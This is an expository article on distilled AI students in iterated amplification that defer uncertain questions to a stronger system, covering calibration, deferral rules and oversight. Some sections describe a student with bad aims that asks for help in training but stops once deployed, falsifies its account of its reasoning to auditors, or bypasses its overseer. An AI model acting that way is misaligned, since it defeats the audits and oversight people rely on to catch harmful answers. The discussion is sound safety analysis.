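# Distilled AI models that defer hard or high-stakes inputs to a stronger system

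## Distilled students, amplified systems and what deferral means

Iterated amplification and distillation is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks too hard for a person to demonstrate or judge. In the amplification step, a person, or a model standing in for one, answers a hard question by breaking it up and giving the pieces to many copies of the current AI model. The person and the copies together form the amplified system, which is slow. In the distillation step, a new model, called the student, learns to give the same answers quickly and alone. The student then helps answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

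The student takes less compute to run than the system it imitates, but its answers are worse. One remedy, called deferral, is to let the student answer most questions and pass the rest to the amplified system or another stronger system. Deferral helps only if the student's uncertainty signals identify the questions it would get wrong.

### The loop

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, worked the method out for question answering. Call the person $H$ and the student $X$. To answer a question, $H$ thinks of a subquestion, gets $X$'s answer to it, thinks of another, and after a fixed number of these writes a final answer. $X$ then trains on the pairs of questions and final answers, so each round has the form

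$$X_{t+1} = \text{Distill}\big(\text{Amplify}^{H}(X_t)\big).$$

One of their five test tasks shows how this process can make progress. A rule sends each of 64 items to some other item, and the question is where a given item lands after $k$ applications of the rule. $H$ can look up a single step and can split longer questions in half, so to go twelve steps, it goes six and then six more from there. At the start, $X$ answers at random and $H$ manages only two or three steps unaided. $X$ learns to copy those answers. Once $X$ is reliable at two and three steps, $H$ can use it to answer for four to seven, and $X$ learns those answers too. Eventually $X$ answers for sixty-odd steps directly, without splitting the question.

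Since a person's time is scarce, Christiano and colleagues also trained a second model to predict $H$'s decisions and used it to produce most of the training answers. The permutation task needed about 7,000 queries to $H$, whereas ordinary supervised learning on tasks of this kind took tens of millions of correct answers. But $H$ in these experiments was a hand-written algorithm. The experiments show that the loop can run stably. They don't show whether people can split up messy real questions, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

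*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post on Christiano's scheme, applies the same loop to the less clearly defined job of a personal assistant. A person assigns one copy of the model to find a meeting time and another to balance the client's budget, then combines the results. The post compares this with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that uses a slow search over possible moves to improve on a neural network's first guess, then trains the network to predict the result of the search.

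### What the student learns to match

Distillation predates this use. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained small networks on the full set of probabilities that a large one assigned to the possible answers. The probabilities of wrong answers also carry information. For example, an image of a BMW is far more likely to be mistaken for a garbage truck than for a carrot. To make these small probabilities larger, they flattened the distribution by raising the "temperature" $T$ in the formula that turns a network's raw scores $z_i$ into probabilities, $q_i = e^{z_i/T} / \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$. On a standard test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors. A smaller one made 146 after ordinary training and 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's flattened probabilities.

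The usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two output distributions, averaged over questions $x$. Writing $p_A$ for the amplified system and $p_S$ for the student,

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{y} p_A(y \mid x)\,\log \frac{p_A(y \mid x)}{p_S(y \mid x)}\Big].$$

The loss is zero only where the distributions agree. Suppose that on a question about a drug dose the amplified system puts 0.90 on "halve it", 0.08 on "keep it" and 0.02 on "stop the drug", while the student puts 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The loss is then about 0.12. When the training data contain only one sampled answer per question, as in Christiano's experiments, the student minimises $-\log p_S$ of that answer. On average, this equals the same loss plus a constant.

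The divergence is asymmetric, so its direction matters when the student is too small to copy everything. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) describes the difference. Forward KL, the form above, pushes the student to cover the teacher's whole range of responses. Reverse KL swaps the two distributions, which lets the student concentrate on the behaviour it can represent and penalises responses the teacher would rarely give. Reverse KL is now common for language models, usually with the student generating the text and the teacher scoring each token. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models trained this way.

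### Why the student must fail somewhere

Hinton and his colleagues remarked in passing that the small model typically cannot match its targets exactly. One reason is size, and a counting argument in *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) makes it precise. A model with $W$ parameters of $b$ bits each has at most $2^{bW}$ settings, hence at most that many behaviours. If there are $K$ unrelated questions with $V$ possible answers each, there are $V^K$ ways the facts could be. A model that can store any of them therefore needs

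$$W \ge \frac{K \log_2 V}{b}.$$

For a million unrelated facts with 1,024 possible answers each, that is ten million bits.

The number of bits a parameter holds in practice is less certain. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier estimates of about 2 and about 3.6, which would mean the million facts need roughly five million or three million parameters. Its own experiments, with far longer training and a careful search over settings, suggest that such estimates understate what transformers can store. The width needed to memorise $N$ facts grew only with the logarithm of $N$, up to about 50,000 facts. The counting bound still holds, because the embedding table, which the paper counts separately, grows with the number of entities. Better training can therefore raise the limit on a student's stored knowledge but cannot remove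 it.

Speed also limits what a student can do. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a student that answers in one pass can do only so much work in sequence, however long the question is. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that such fixed-depth computation can reach, and prove that no training method lifts a transformer above it unless the model writes out intermediate steps. One task gives the model a long list of shuffles, drawn from a certain set of sixty, and asks for the single shuffle that has the same effect as the whole list. As the list grows, the ceiling falls to one in sixty, which is no better than guessing. Small transformers without written steps fell to that level in experiments once the list was too long for their depth. On two sets of mathematics problems, erasing the written reasoning of open models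 lowered their accuracy by between 0.52 and 0.82. A student allowed to reason at length escapes this limit but loses some of the speed that justified distilling it.

More data does not close the gap either. Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee for reverse-KL distillation that has two terms. The first shrinks as training examples accumulate. The second is a multiple of the divergence between the teacher and the best student of the given size and design, so it remains if no such student equals the teacher. A better teacher does not always help. When Li and colleagues distilled a 7-billion-parameter model into a 1.5-billion-parameter one that initially scored slightly lower, the student lost what it had gained from earlier reinforcement learning.

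These errors carry over to harder questions in the amplification loop. Christiano and colleagues found that the student was always less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating. The amplified system was also slightly less accurate on each harder level of question than the student was on the level below, because it needs several correct subanswers at once. If the student answers each of two subquestions correctly 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets both right about 96% of the time.

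None of this controls which questions the student gets wrong. The loss is an average over the training questions, so a student with limited capacity lowers it most by using that capacity on common questions, and it can get a rare question badly wrong while barely raising the average.

### Passing a question back

Consider a hospital that uses a student to answer medication questions from its wards. The amplified system is a pharmacist who works with many calls to an earlier student: one call checks for interactions, another reads the kidney results, a third works out the dose. That takes twenty minutes and is usually right. The student takes a second. A nurse asks how much of an antibiotic to give a patient whose kidneys are failing, and the student can either answer or pass the question back to the pharmacist. (Whether the original scheme leaves room for such calls once training is over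 is a separate matter.)

*Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) describes a real system of this general kind. It sorts clinical notes in three languages into six diagnostic categories and selects some of its outputs for verification based on its confidence.

The deferral rate is the share of questions the student sends to the pharmacist. If 1,000 questions arrive in a week and the student sends 100, the deferral rate is 10%, and coverage, the share the student keeps, is 90%. Selective risk is the student's error rate on the questions it keeps. Deferring fewer questions saves the pharmacist's time, and deferring more is safer if the pharmacist is good, but neither helps much if the student keeps the questions it is likely to get wrong.

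Researchers study three versions of the arrangement. In selective prediction, the student either answers or abstains. The rule only has to choose which questions to drop, not who handles them. In learning to defer, the student either answers or hands the question to a specific expert, here the duty pharmacist. The rule accounts for that expert's strengths, so the student may keep a difficult question if the pharmacist would do no better on it. In a cascade, the student always runs first, and a rule uses its output to decide whether to run the next, more expensive model. The chain can include several models, and the user gets the answer from the last one run.

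### Calibration and discrimination

All of these need some measure of the student's doubt. Suppose the student attaches to each answer a confidence between 0 and 1. It is calibrated, in the standard definition that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give, if a fraction $p$ of the answers with confidence $p$ are right. The usual yardstick is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the $N$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and weights the gaps by the size of the bins:

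$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Here are invented figures for the hospital's 1,000 questions, with the student answering all of them:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 552 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.018 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.020 |

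The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.068. The student is overconfident throughout, and 19.8% of its answers are wrong. If it defers the 100 questions in the bottom row, its selective risk falls to 15.3%. If it also defers the middle row, the deferral rate rises to 40% and the selective risk falls to 8%, still above the 5% error rate that a confidence of 0.95 implies.

Those cuts were useful because right answers tended to sit higher in the table than wrong ones. This property is called discrimination, and its usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. With ties counted as half, the student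 in the table scores about 0.75.

A student can have either property without the other. Suppose two students each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. The first gives every right answer a confidence of 0.95 and every wrong one 0.85. Its ECE is $0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.85 = 0.21$, which is very poor, because answers marked 85% certain are never right. Yet its AUROC is 1, and deferring every answer below 0.90 sends exactly the 20 wrong ones to the pharmacist. The second student gives every answer a confidence of 0.80. Its ECE is 0, but its AUROC is 0.5, and a confidence cutoff can only defer everything or nothing. *CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence in language models, warns that ECE alone can mislead in this way.

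Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC the less useful of the two measures in deployment, because a user can't learn from it how far to trust a given confidence score. That is a fair objection for a nurse reading "95% sure" beside a dose. They point to wrong drug dosages in medical answers and to invented cases stated with complete assurance in legal ones. For deferral, though, AUROC seems to matter more. A hospital with a few hundred checked answers can find the right cutoff for the first student by trial, but can do nothing with the second. Calibration becomes necessary when there are no checked answers for setting the cutoff, or when the rule must balance the probability of an error against the cost of the pharmacist's time.

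Calibration is also the easier of the two to repair after training. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that adjusting a single temperature was often the most effective fix. For the research assistant described in *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025), a correction that adjusted confidence scores without reversing their order reduced ECE from 0.325 to 0.164. The area under its curve of error rate against coverage, which depends on the ranking, barely changed, from 0.079 to 0.076.

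Measured systems fall between the two invented students. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) audited decision models in English and Portuguese and found AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.96. One system made 6 errors among the 819 Portuguese answers it gave with a confidence of 0.97 or more. Another had an ECE of 0.045 over all its Portuguese questions but 0.312 on those about dates and times. Small groups inflate ECE somewhat, though probably not by that much. A hospital that checked only overall ECE could fail to notice that a student's confidence is sound for adult doses but badly off for children's.

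## What deferral at run time changes in iterated amplification

In Christiano's scheme, the student learns during training to consult its overseer when it is unsure. Alex Zhu explains why in *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018). If a person delegates oversight through a chain of a hundred assistants, the last one may badly misunderstand what the person wanted, even if every assistant meant well. Zhu's remedy is to train each student to be cautious as well as helpful, so that it asks whenever it is uncertain what the overseer would approve of. The overseer is the amplified system, and the earlier students inside it also either answer confidently or ask. Christiano endorsed the FAQ as a reasonable account of his views.

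A commenter on the FAQ asked whether the student may also consult the overseer at run time and, if so, whether the scheme depends on this or the student should be safe without it. The commenter had found no clear statement on the matter. The reply was that the overseer may be unavailable, so the student may have to act without asking. The goal is a student that tries to do the right thing given its uncertainty. Whether the outcome is good then depends on the student's competence and the difficulty of the situation, and access to the overseer can make the problem easier.

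On that interpretation, run-time deferral is useful, but the scheme cannot depend on it. If the nurse's question about the antibiotic arrives when the pharmacist is unreachable, a student of the kind the reply describes might recommend a first dose that is safe however the kidney results are interpreted, and leave the decision about the second dose to the pharmacist.

*My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020) reproduces Christiano's comments on a draft, including one that says the scheme is meant to avoid intentional catastrophic actions and isn't really meant to avoid catastrophic mistakes. In another comment, he adds that people can handle the mistakes of a well-meaning AI system as they would a human assistant's, by making it more competent or by keeping it out of settings where its failures would be catastrophic. Deferral applies the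 second remedy one question at a time. The student stays in use on the ward, but a stronger system answers the questions the student might get dangerously wrong.

### Two demands in place of one

The argument that the loop stays safe is an induction. It starts with an acceptable first student, meaning one whose answers may be imperfect but do no serious harm. Amplifying an acceptable student gives an acceptable system, and distilling that system gives another acceptable student. Both steps are open to doubt. Zhu considers the objection that small losses in distillation could add up over a hundred rounds. He replies that imitation mainly gets the new student started, and that most of the assurance comes from further training. In that training, the amplified system rewards behaviour it approves of and questions the student about its reasoning, while testers construct situations that tempt the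 student to misbehave.

Without deferral, all this training has to make the student acceptable on every question it could receive. With deferral, the student must be acceptable on the questions it keeps, and it must choose correctly which ones to keep. Let $G_S$ be the set of questions on which the student's answer would be acceptable, $G_A$ the same set for the amplified system, and $K$ the questions the student keeps. The old requirement was that $G_S$ contain everything. The new one is

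$$K \subseteq G_S \quad \text{and} \quad K^{c} \subseteq G_A,$$

where $K^c$ is the set of deferred questions. A student that defers everything meets the first condition trivially, but it saves no time, so the student must also keep enough questions to be worth having.

A guarantee this strict is probably out of reach, so it helps to write the same thing as a probability:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{student harmful})\,P(\text{keep} \mid \text{student harmful}) + P(\text{defer, stronger system harmful}).$$

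If one student answer in 1,000 would be harmful, and the student answers 5% of those questions itself instead of deferring them, then about one question in 20,000 gets a harmful answer from the student, a twentyfold reduction. But the 5% has to hold for the questions that would get harmful answers, and these are rare. A hospital that checked 1,000 of the student's answers would expect to find one harmful answer, far too few to estimate how often the student defers such questions.

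Deferral has had little part in the case for the scheme's safety. *List of resolved confusions about IDA* notes that people working on the scheme usually expect the distillation step to use reinforcement learning, although summaries often describe it as supervised learning. A commenter on the list was still unsure why anyone should expect the resulting systems to avoid catastrophe, and offered three possible reasons. The process might start from safe human judgment, with amplification keeping it safe. Systems that are roughly willing to accept correction might become more so over time. Or researchers might invent techniques that control a system's worst-case behaviour, which the commenter took to be Christiano's own answer. With run-time deferral, those techniques would have to control fewer of the distilled model's answers, but they would also have to control the deferral rule.

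### Whether choosing is easier than answering

The permutation task from Christiano's experiments shows how deciding whether to defer can be easier than answering. If a student that is reliable up to seven steps receives a question about twelve, it must follow the item through twelve moves to answer, but it only needs to notice that twelve is more than seven to defer correctly. The student could even set its limit at six or five and still never keep a question it would get wrong. It would defer some questions it could have answered correctly, but that only takes extra time.

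The difficulty of most questions is not this clear from their wording. For example, if the right dose depends on a drug the nurse has not mentioned, nothing in the question distinguishes it from a routine one.

The student is also limited in how precisely it can choose which questions to defer. If it could mark exactly the yes-or-no questions it was about to get wrong, it could reverse those answers and always be right, so perfect deferral on such questions is as hard as perfect answering. Similarly, if it could identify a group of yes-or-no questions on which it was wrong more than half the time, it would do better to reverse all its answers in that group. A student that already makes full use of what it can detect is therefore right on at least half of any group it can identify, so it must defer at least 40 questions to catch 20 wrong answers. This limit is looser for questions with many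 possible answers, because knowing that one answer is wrong does not reveal the right one.

Knowing when to defer does look easier than being right about everything, provided the student may defer generously and can see the signs of difficulty. Distillation doesn't ensure either condition. The student learns both when to defer and what to answer from training data, and rare questions have little influence on either. Guarantees for unfamiliar questions are even harder to get. Zhu counts worst-case guarantees among the scheme's main open problems. He adds that a formal account of the cautious disposition Christiano wants might first require a formal account of good reasoning, including calibration about uncertainty. The scheme therefore does not yet fully provide a student that knows when to defer.

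### A stronger system made of students

Deferral is limited in what it can repair because the amplified system that receives the deferred questions contains earlier students. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* describes one round in terms of ability levels. A system starts at level $X$, amplification raises it to $X + a$, and distillation lowers it to $X + a - d$. The round makes progress only if $a$ is greater than $d$. When the new student defers to the amplified system it was trained on, it recovers only the loss $d$ on that question.

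Deferral helps only on questions in $G_A$ but outside $G_S$. Suppose a pharmacist relies on the earlier student to check drug interactions, and that student misses one between a certain antibiotic and a certain blood thinner. The amplified system then misses it too, and the new student learns the wrong answer. If the new student defers the question, it gets the same wrong answer back. It may well not defer, because every training example treated the combination as safe. Only the pharmacist, or some source of information outside the loop, can correct the error.

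Deferral could still slow the build-up of errors inside the amplified system. At 98% accuracy per subanswer, the figure used earlier, all ten subanswers to a ten-part question are right about 82% of the time. If the student defers half of the subquestions it would get wrong, and the stronger system answers those correctly, each subanswer is right 99% of the time and all ten are right about 90% of the time. The next round's student then trains on better answers. The drawback is that students call other students, in a chain that can grow long.

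### A student that does not ask

All this assumes the student cooperates. A student with bad aims could learn to ask for help throughout training and then stop asking once deployed, at least on the questions that matter to those aims. A rule that relies on the student to report its own doubt cannot prevent this.

Zhu describes a safeguard that does not wait for the student to ask. The amplified system picks some of the student's actions at random, examines the reasoning behind them thoroughly, and penalises the student severely if it finds subversion. Thorough examination is too expensive to do often, so the penalty has to make up for the low odds of being caught. If the chance of an audit is $q$, the student gains $g$ from a bad action that escapes notice, and it loses $F$ when an audit exposes one, then the bad action does not pay when

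$$qF > (1-q)\,g.$$

If 1% of actions are audited, the penalty must exceed 99 times the gain. Zhu makes the same point with the example of a taxpayer who is 99% sure of getting away with evasion but faces a huge punishment if caught.

The calculation assumes that the student weighs future penalties against gains and that the audit can detect subversion. Zhu expects the audit to detect it because the amplified system is much stronger than the student and can evaluate every part of the thinking behind a plan. But he also says that extracting useful information from the inner workings of machine-learning systems is an unsolved problem. Without a solution, an auditor sees only the student's account of its reasoning, which a student with bad aims has good reason to falsify.

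Another approach takes the decision to defer away from the student. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, the main agent proposes actions and scores them by its own preferences, while several separate overseers assess each action for things like scope and safety. The candidates always include a cautious option, such as deferring or doing nothing. An agent that never reports its doubts can still end up deferring. But the overseers must then notice the danger themselves, and the hospital has to run them even on questions the student would have answered alone.

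### The human in the counterfactual loop

Christiano had earlier proposed a different way to use an overseer who has little time, which he described on his AI control blog and in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*. A system that wants feedback on a decision proceeds as follows:

1. It flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a very small probability, say 0.001%.
2. On heads, it gives a person the relevant context and asks for feedback, which may arrive long after the decision.
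3. On heads and tails alike, it predicts what feedback the person would eventually give if the coin came up heads.
4. It acts on the prediction as though the person had given that feedback.

Even when the coin lands heads and the person is consulted, their answer need not decide the current case. The consultation is meant to give the system a real event to predict, and its result can improve later predictions. The system must not be able to know in advance how the coin will land, since otherwise it could predict carefully only when someone was going to check.

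This lets the person think for hours about a decision that the machine makes in a second. One person can also oversee thousands of machines by reviewing a few decisions a day. A committee, or in principle a whole electorate, could fill the person's role. In *Counterfactual Human Oversight*, the summary of a $50,000 grant, Christiano presented the idea as a middle course between direct human control, which becomes more limiting and expensive as AI becomes more capable, and a fully autonomous system, which may pursue the wrong goal.

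The predictor does the same job as a distilled student. Christiano played down the novelty, arguing in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* that the analysis applies more or less directly to ordinary supervised learning. The title of a later post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, states much the same equivalence.

How well the arrangement works depends on how strong the predictor is. If it is strong, Christiano argues, any failure is either a rare prediction error or one that the person would have made too. A weak predictor will make errors that a person on the spot would have caught, though not because it prefers different outcomes. To test the predictor in some cases, he suggests recording the circumstances of a decision, letting people deliberate about it at length, and checking whether the machine or a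 person deciding quickly better predicts their conclusion. A weak predictor also needs more frequent consultations to learn from. If only 0.001% of questions led to a consultation, a hospital with 1,000 questions a week would consult the pharmacist about once every two years, so such a low rate makes sense only if many hospitals share the student.

Deferral at run time does not force a system to cooperate. Arbital's page acknowledges that any form of oversight depends on the system's cooperation, and that a flexible system would have many chances to bypass the person overseeing it. Christiano thought it more realistic to ensure that the system had no motive to bypass the person than to make bypassing them impossible.

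### Asking at random and asking in doubt

With the coin, questions are chosen regardless of the student's confidence, whereas a deferring student defers a question because its confidence is low. In the invented hospital example, the pharmacist corrects 60 of the week's 198 wrong answers by answering the 100 questions with the lowest confidence, but only about 20 by answering 100 questions chosen at random.

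Deferring the 100 least confident answers catches far fewer confident errors than deferring 100 at random. The student gives 48 wrong answers with a confidence of 0.95. The least confident 100 include none of these, while the random 100 include about five. The hospital also can't learn from the deferred questions how often the student is wrong on the ones it answers itself.

The hospital could give the pharmacist 90 questions chosen for low confidence and 10 chosen at random from the rest. It would then catch about 56 errors a week instead of 60. After a year it would have about 340 random checks of answers marked 0.95, enough to estimate their error rate at 8%, give or take about three points. That estimate is just precise enough to distinguish the rate from the 5% implied by the student's confidence. The checks could also serve as training data.

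Random checks at this rate do little to prevent rare disasters. If one kept answer in 20,000 is harmful, ten checks a week will find one about every 38 years on average. Reducing that risk depends on the deferral rule, separate overseers or a student that is safer to begin with.

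## Deferring when the student's own confidence is low

The simplest deferral rule defers every question on which the student's confidence falls below a cutoff. C. K. Chow worked out how to set this cutoff while studying machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) looked for the design that minimises the expected loss from the machine's decisions, or the one that makes the fewest errors at a given refusal rate.

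### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and deferring a question costs $c$. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the student's answer to question $x$ is right. Answering then costs $1 - p(x)$ on average, while deferring costs $c$ for certain. The student should therefore defer when $1 - p(x) > c$, or equivalently when

$$p(x) < 1 - c.$$

If the two costs are equal, either choice will do. At $c = 0.1$, the student should answer only questions it has at least a 90% chance of getting right. On a yes-or-no question, the more likely answer is right at least half the time, so deferring has no advantage once $c$ reaches 0.5.

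In the hospital, $c$ represents the pharmacist's time and the nurse's wait. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule with a separate cost $c(x)$ for each input, so the hospital could set a higher cost for deferring at night, when one pharmacist covers every ward. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) also allows some errors to have a higher cost than others. The student then picks the answer with the lowest expected loss and defers if that loss exceeds the cost of deferring.

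Under Chow's rule, every question the student keeps has an error probability of at most $c$, so its selective risk is at most $c$. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) point out in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* that a designer could therefore control the error rate just by setting the cost of deferral.

A stranger consequence appears in Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*: the error rate follows from the deferral rate alone. To see why, raise the cost of deferral slightly, from $s$ to $s + ds$. The questions the student now keeps, and would have deferred before, are those with an error probability of about $s$. If $D(s)$ is the deferral rate at cost $s$, adding up these newly kept questions gives the share of all questions that the student keeps and gets wrong:

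$$E(c) = -\int_0^c s \, dD(s).$$

A hospital could thus learn its student's error rate without checking any answers, provided that the student's probabilities were accurate. They were not accurate in the earlier table of 1,000 questions, where the student gave 600 answers with a confidence of 0.95. That confidence implies 30 errors, but the student made 48.

### When the stated confidence is wrong

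The rule depends on $p(x)$, but the student can only estimate it. Suppose that $c = 0.1$ and that the student reports a confidence of 0.95 on each of 1,000 questions but is right on 80% of them. Since 0.95 is above the cutoff of 0.90, the student answers them all and makes 200 errors. Deferring them would have been equivalent to making 100 errors. Underconfidence causes unnecessary deferrals. A student that reports 0.85 but is right 97% of the time defers all 1,000 questions, which is equivalent to making 100 errors, when answering them would have produced 30.

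Miscalibration only matters if it puts the confidence on the wrong side of the cutoff. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates this with $c = 0.2$, where true probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above the cutoff of 0.8. The hospital's student is overconfident at every level, yet at $c = 0.1$ it still makes the right choices. It keeps the answers marked 0.95, which are right 92% of the time, and defers those marked 0.80 and 0.60, which are right 70% and 40% of the time. At $c = 0.25$ the cutoff drops to 0.75, and the student keeps the 300 answers marked 0.80. Their 90 errors add 90 to the total loss, while deferring all 300 would have added only 75.

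If the student is overconfident by a similar amount on every kind of question, the hospital can correct for this by raising the cutoff. But suppose that when the student's confidence is 0.90, it is right on 95% of questions about adult doses and 75% of questions about children's doses. At $c = 0.1$, the hospital should keep the adult questions and defer the children's, but no single cutoff can do both. Separate cutoffs would work if the hospital knows which groups to separate.

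### The risk-coverage curve

Often nobody can say what $c$ is. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a self-driving car that hands control back to its driver, where any figure for the cost of doing so would be hard to defend. The alternative is to work out what every possible cutoff would achieve and then choose among them. Let $\kappa(x)$ be the student's confidence and $\theta$ the cutoff. Coverage and selective risk are then

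$$\phi(\theta) = P\big(\kappa(x) \ge \theta\big), \qquad R(\theta) = \frac{P\big(\text{student wrong and } \kappa(x) \ge \theta\big)}{\phi(\theta)}.$$

Plotting $R$ against $\phi$ for all values of $\theta$ gives the risk-coverage curve. The hospital's table has three points on this curve: 19.8% risk at full coverage, 15.3% at 90% and 8% at 60%.

El-Yaniv and Wiener describe several ways of choosing a point. If the pharmacist has time for only 100 questions a week, the hospital takes the lowest risk it can get at that deferral rate, which is a risk of 15.3%. If it wants a selective risk of at most 10%, it defers as few questions as that limit allows, here 400. If it can assign a loss $c$ to each deferral, it minimises the average loss per question, $c(1-\phi) + \phi R$. At $c = 0.25$ this loss is 0.198, 0.163 and 0.148 at the three points, so the hospital should again defer 400.

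The curve depends on the confidence signal as well as on the student. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested two signals on one image classifier with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The first was the highest probability in the network's output. For the second, they ran the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measured how much its output varied. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the first signal and over 20% with the second.

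A risk-coverage curve describes only the answers the student keeps, so the error rate of the whole system takes one more step. Suppose 10,000 questions arrive and the student defers 2,000. It gets 2% of the 8,000 it keeps wrong, which is 160 errors. The stronger system gets 5% of the 2,000 deferred questions wrong, which is another 100. The total is 260 errors, or 2.6%:

$$0.8 \times 0.02 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.026.$$

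A hospital that reported only the 2% would leave out more than a third of the errors. Moving the cutoff changes both terms. Whether the total falls depends on how well the stronger system does on the extra questions it receives, and Chow's fixed cost does not account for that.

### Choosing the cutoff from checked answers

As the two invented students showed, a hospital with a sample of checked answers can find a good cutoff if the student ranks its answers well, even if its confidence is badly calibrated. The hospital sorts the answers by confidence, counts the errors above each possible cutoff, and picks the cutoff that best suits its aim. Only the order of the answers matters. If the hospital squared every confidence in its table, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 would become 0.90, 0.64 and 0.36. The overconfident student would become slightly underconfident, but the possible cutoffs would still separate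 the same questions, so the curve would not change. Counting errors also gives the right choice at $c = 0.25$, where Chow's rule went wrong because it used the student's confidence as the true chance of being correct.

However, the method is biased, because the cutoff that looks best in a sample probably does so partly by chance and will do somewhat worse on new questions. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure corrects for this. The hospital supplies $m$ checked answers, a target error rate, and a small acceptable probability $\delta$ that the guarantee is wrong.

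1. Sort the answers by confidence and try a cutoff in the middle. Suppose the student would keep $n$ of the answers, with $e$ errors among them.
2. Find the error rate $b$ at which so few errors would be a rare piece of luck, by solving

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{k},$$

where $k$ is $\log_2 m$ rounded up, the number of cutoffs the search will try.

3. If $b$ is below the target, lower the cutoff to keep more questions. Otherwise raise it. Repeat until the search has tried $k$ cutoffs.

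With probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the choice of sample, the true selective risk is no higher than $b$ at any cutoff the search tried. This holds for any confidence signal, but if the signal is poor, the search may find no useful cutoff. Of the hospital's 600 answers marked 0.95, 48 were wrong, an observed error rate of 8%. With $m = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $b$ is about 11%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv used $\delta = 0.001$ and checked each guarantee on held-back images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, their network got about 6.5% wrong when it answered everything. With a target error rate of 1%, it answered 79% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On ImageNet, where they counted an answer as right if the true label was among the network's top five, it answered 59% with a 2% target. On a set of small photographs in a hundred categories, it answered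 only 21% with the same target. In every experiment they reported, the error rate on the held-back images stayed below the guaranteed rate.

A hospital would want far stricter targets than these for dangerous answers. Even with a single cutoff fixed in advance, it would have to check about 3,000 kept answers and find none harmful to show, at $\delta = 0.05$, that fewer than one in 1,000 is harmful. To show that fewer than one in 20,000 is harmful, it would have to check about 60,000 and again find none, which would take more than a year even if it checked the answer to every question from its wards.

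### Keeping only what is certain

El-Yaniv and Wiener studied a stricter goal, in which the student makes no errors on the questions it keeps. Suppose the right dose depends on a kidney score, and the true rule is to halve the dose whenever the score is below some whole number from 1 to 100. The student has seen one patient with a score of 30, whose dose was halved, and one with a score of 50, whose dose was not. The number could be anything from 31 to 50. Every rule in that range halves the dose for a score of 20 and leaves it unchanged for a score of 60, so the student can answer both with certainty. For a score of 40, some of the rules halve the dose and others don't, so the student defers.

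No other strategy can keep more questions and still guarantee zero error. If a student answered a question on which two surviving rules disagree, the rule it went against might be the true one. When there are finitely many candidate rules $|F|$, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, coverage after $m$ examples is at least

$$1 - \frac{1}{m}\Big(|F| \ln 2 + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\Big).$$

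With 100 candidates, 1,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 93%.

The result weakens quickly for richer sets of rules. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a case where the candidates are all the straight lines that could divide two groups of points, and the student must defer every input, however many examples it has seen. But they guarantee useful coverage for some kinds of data, such as points that fall in a few bell-shaped clusters.

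For a distilled student, the more serious problem is the assumption that the true rule is among the candidates. A student too small to copy the amplified system has no candidate that is right everywhere, so its candidates could all agree on a wrong answer. El-Yaniv and Wiener's *Agnostic Selective Classification* drops this assumption, but its guarantee is weaker. By deferring some questions, the student can match the best model in its class, but that model may itself make errors. The strategy also requires a search that takes too much computation to carry out exactly.

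### Conformal Cascade

Dou, Lian and Li (2026), in *Conformal Cascade*, replaced the confidence cutoff with a count of the answers that remain plausible. Their method, which they tested on pairs of language models, works on multiple-choice questions. The small model answers the same question 16 times, and each option $a$ gets a score equal to the share of samples that did not choose it:

$$s(x, a) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of samples choosing } a}{16}.$$

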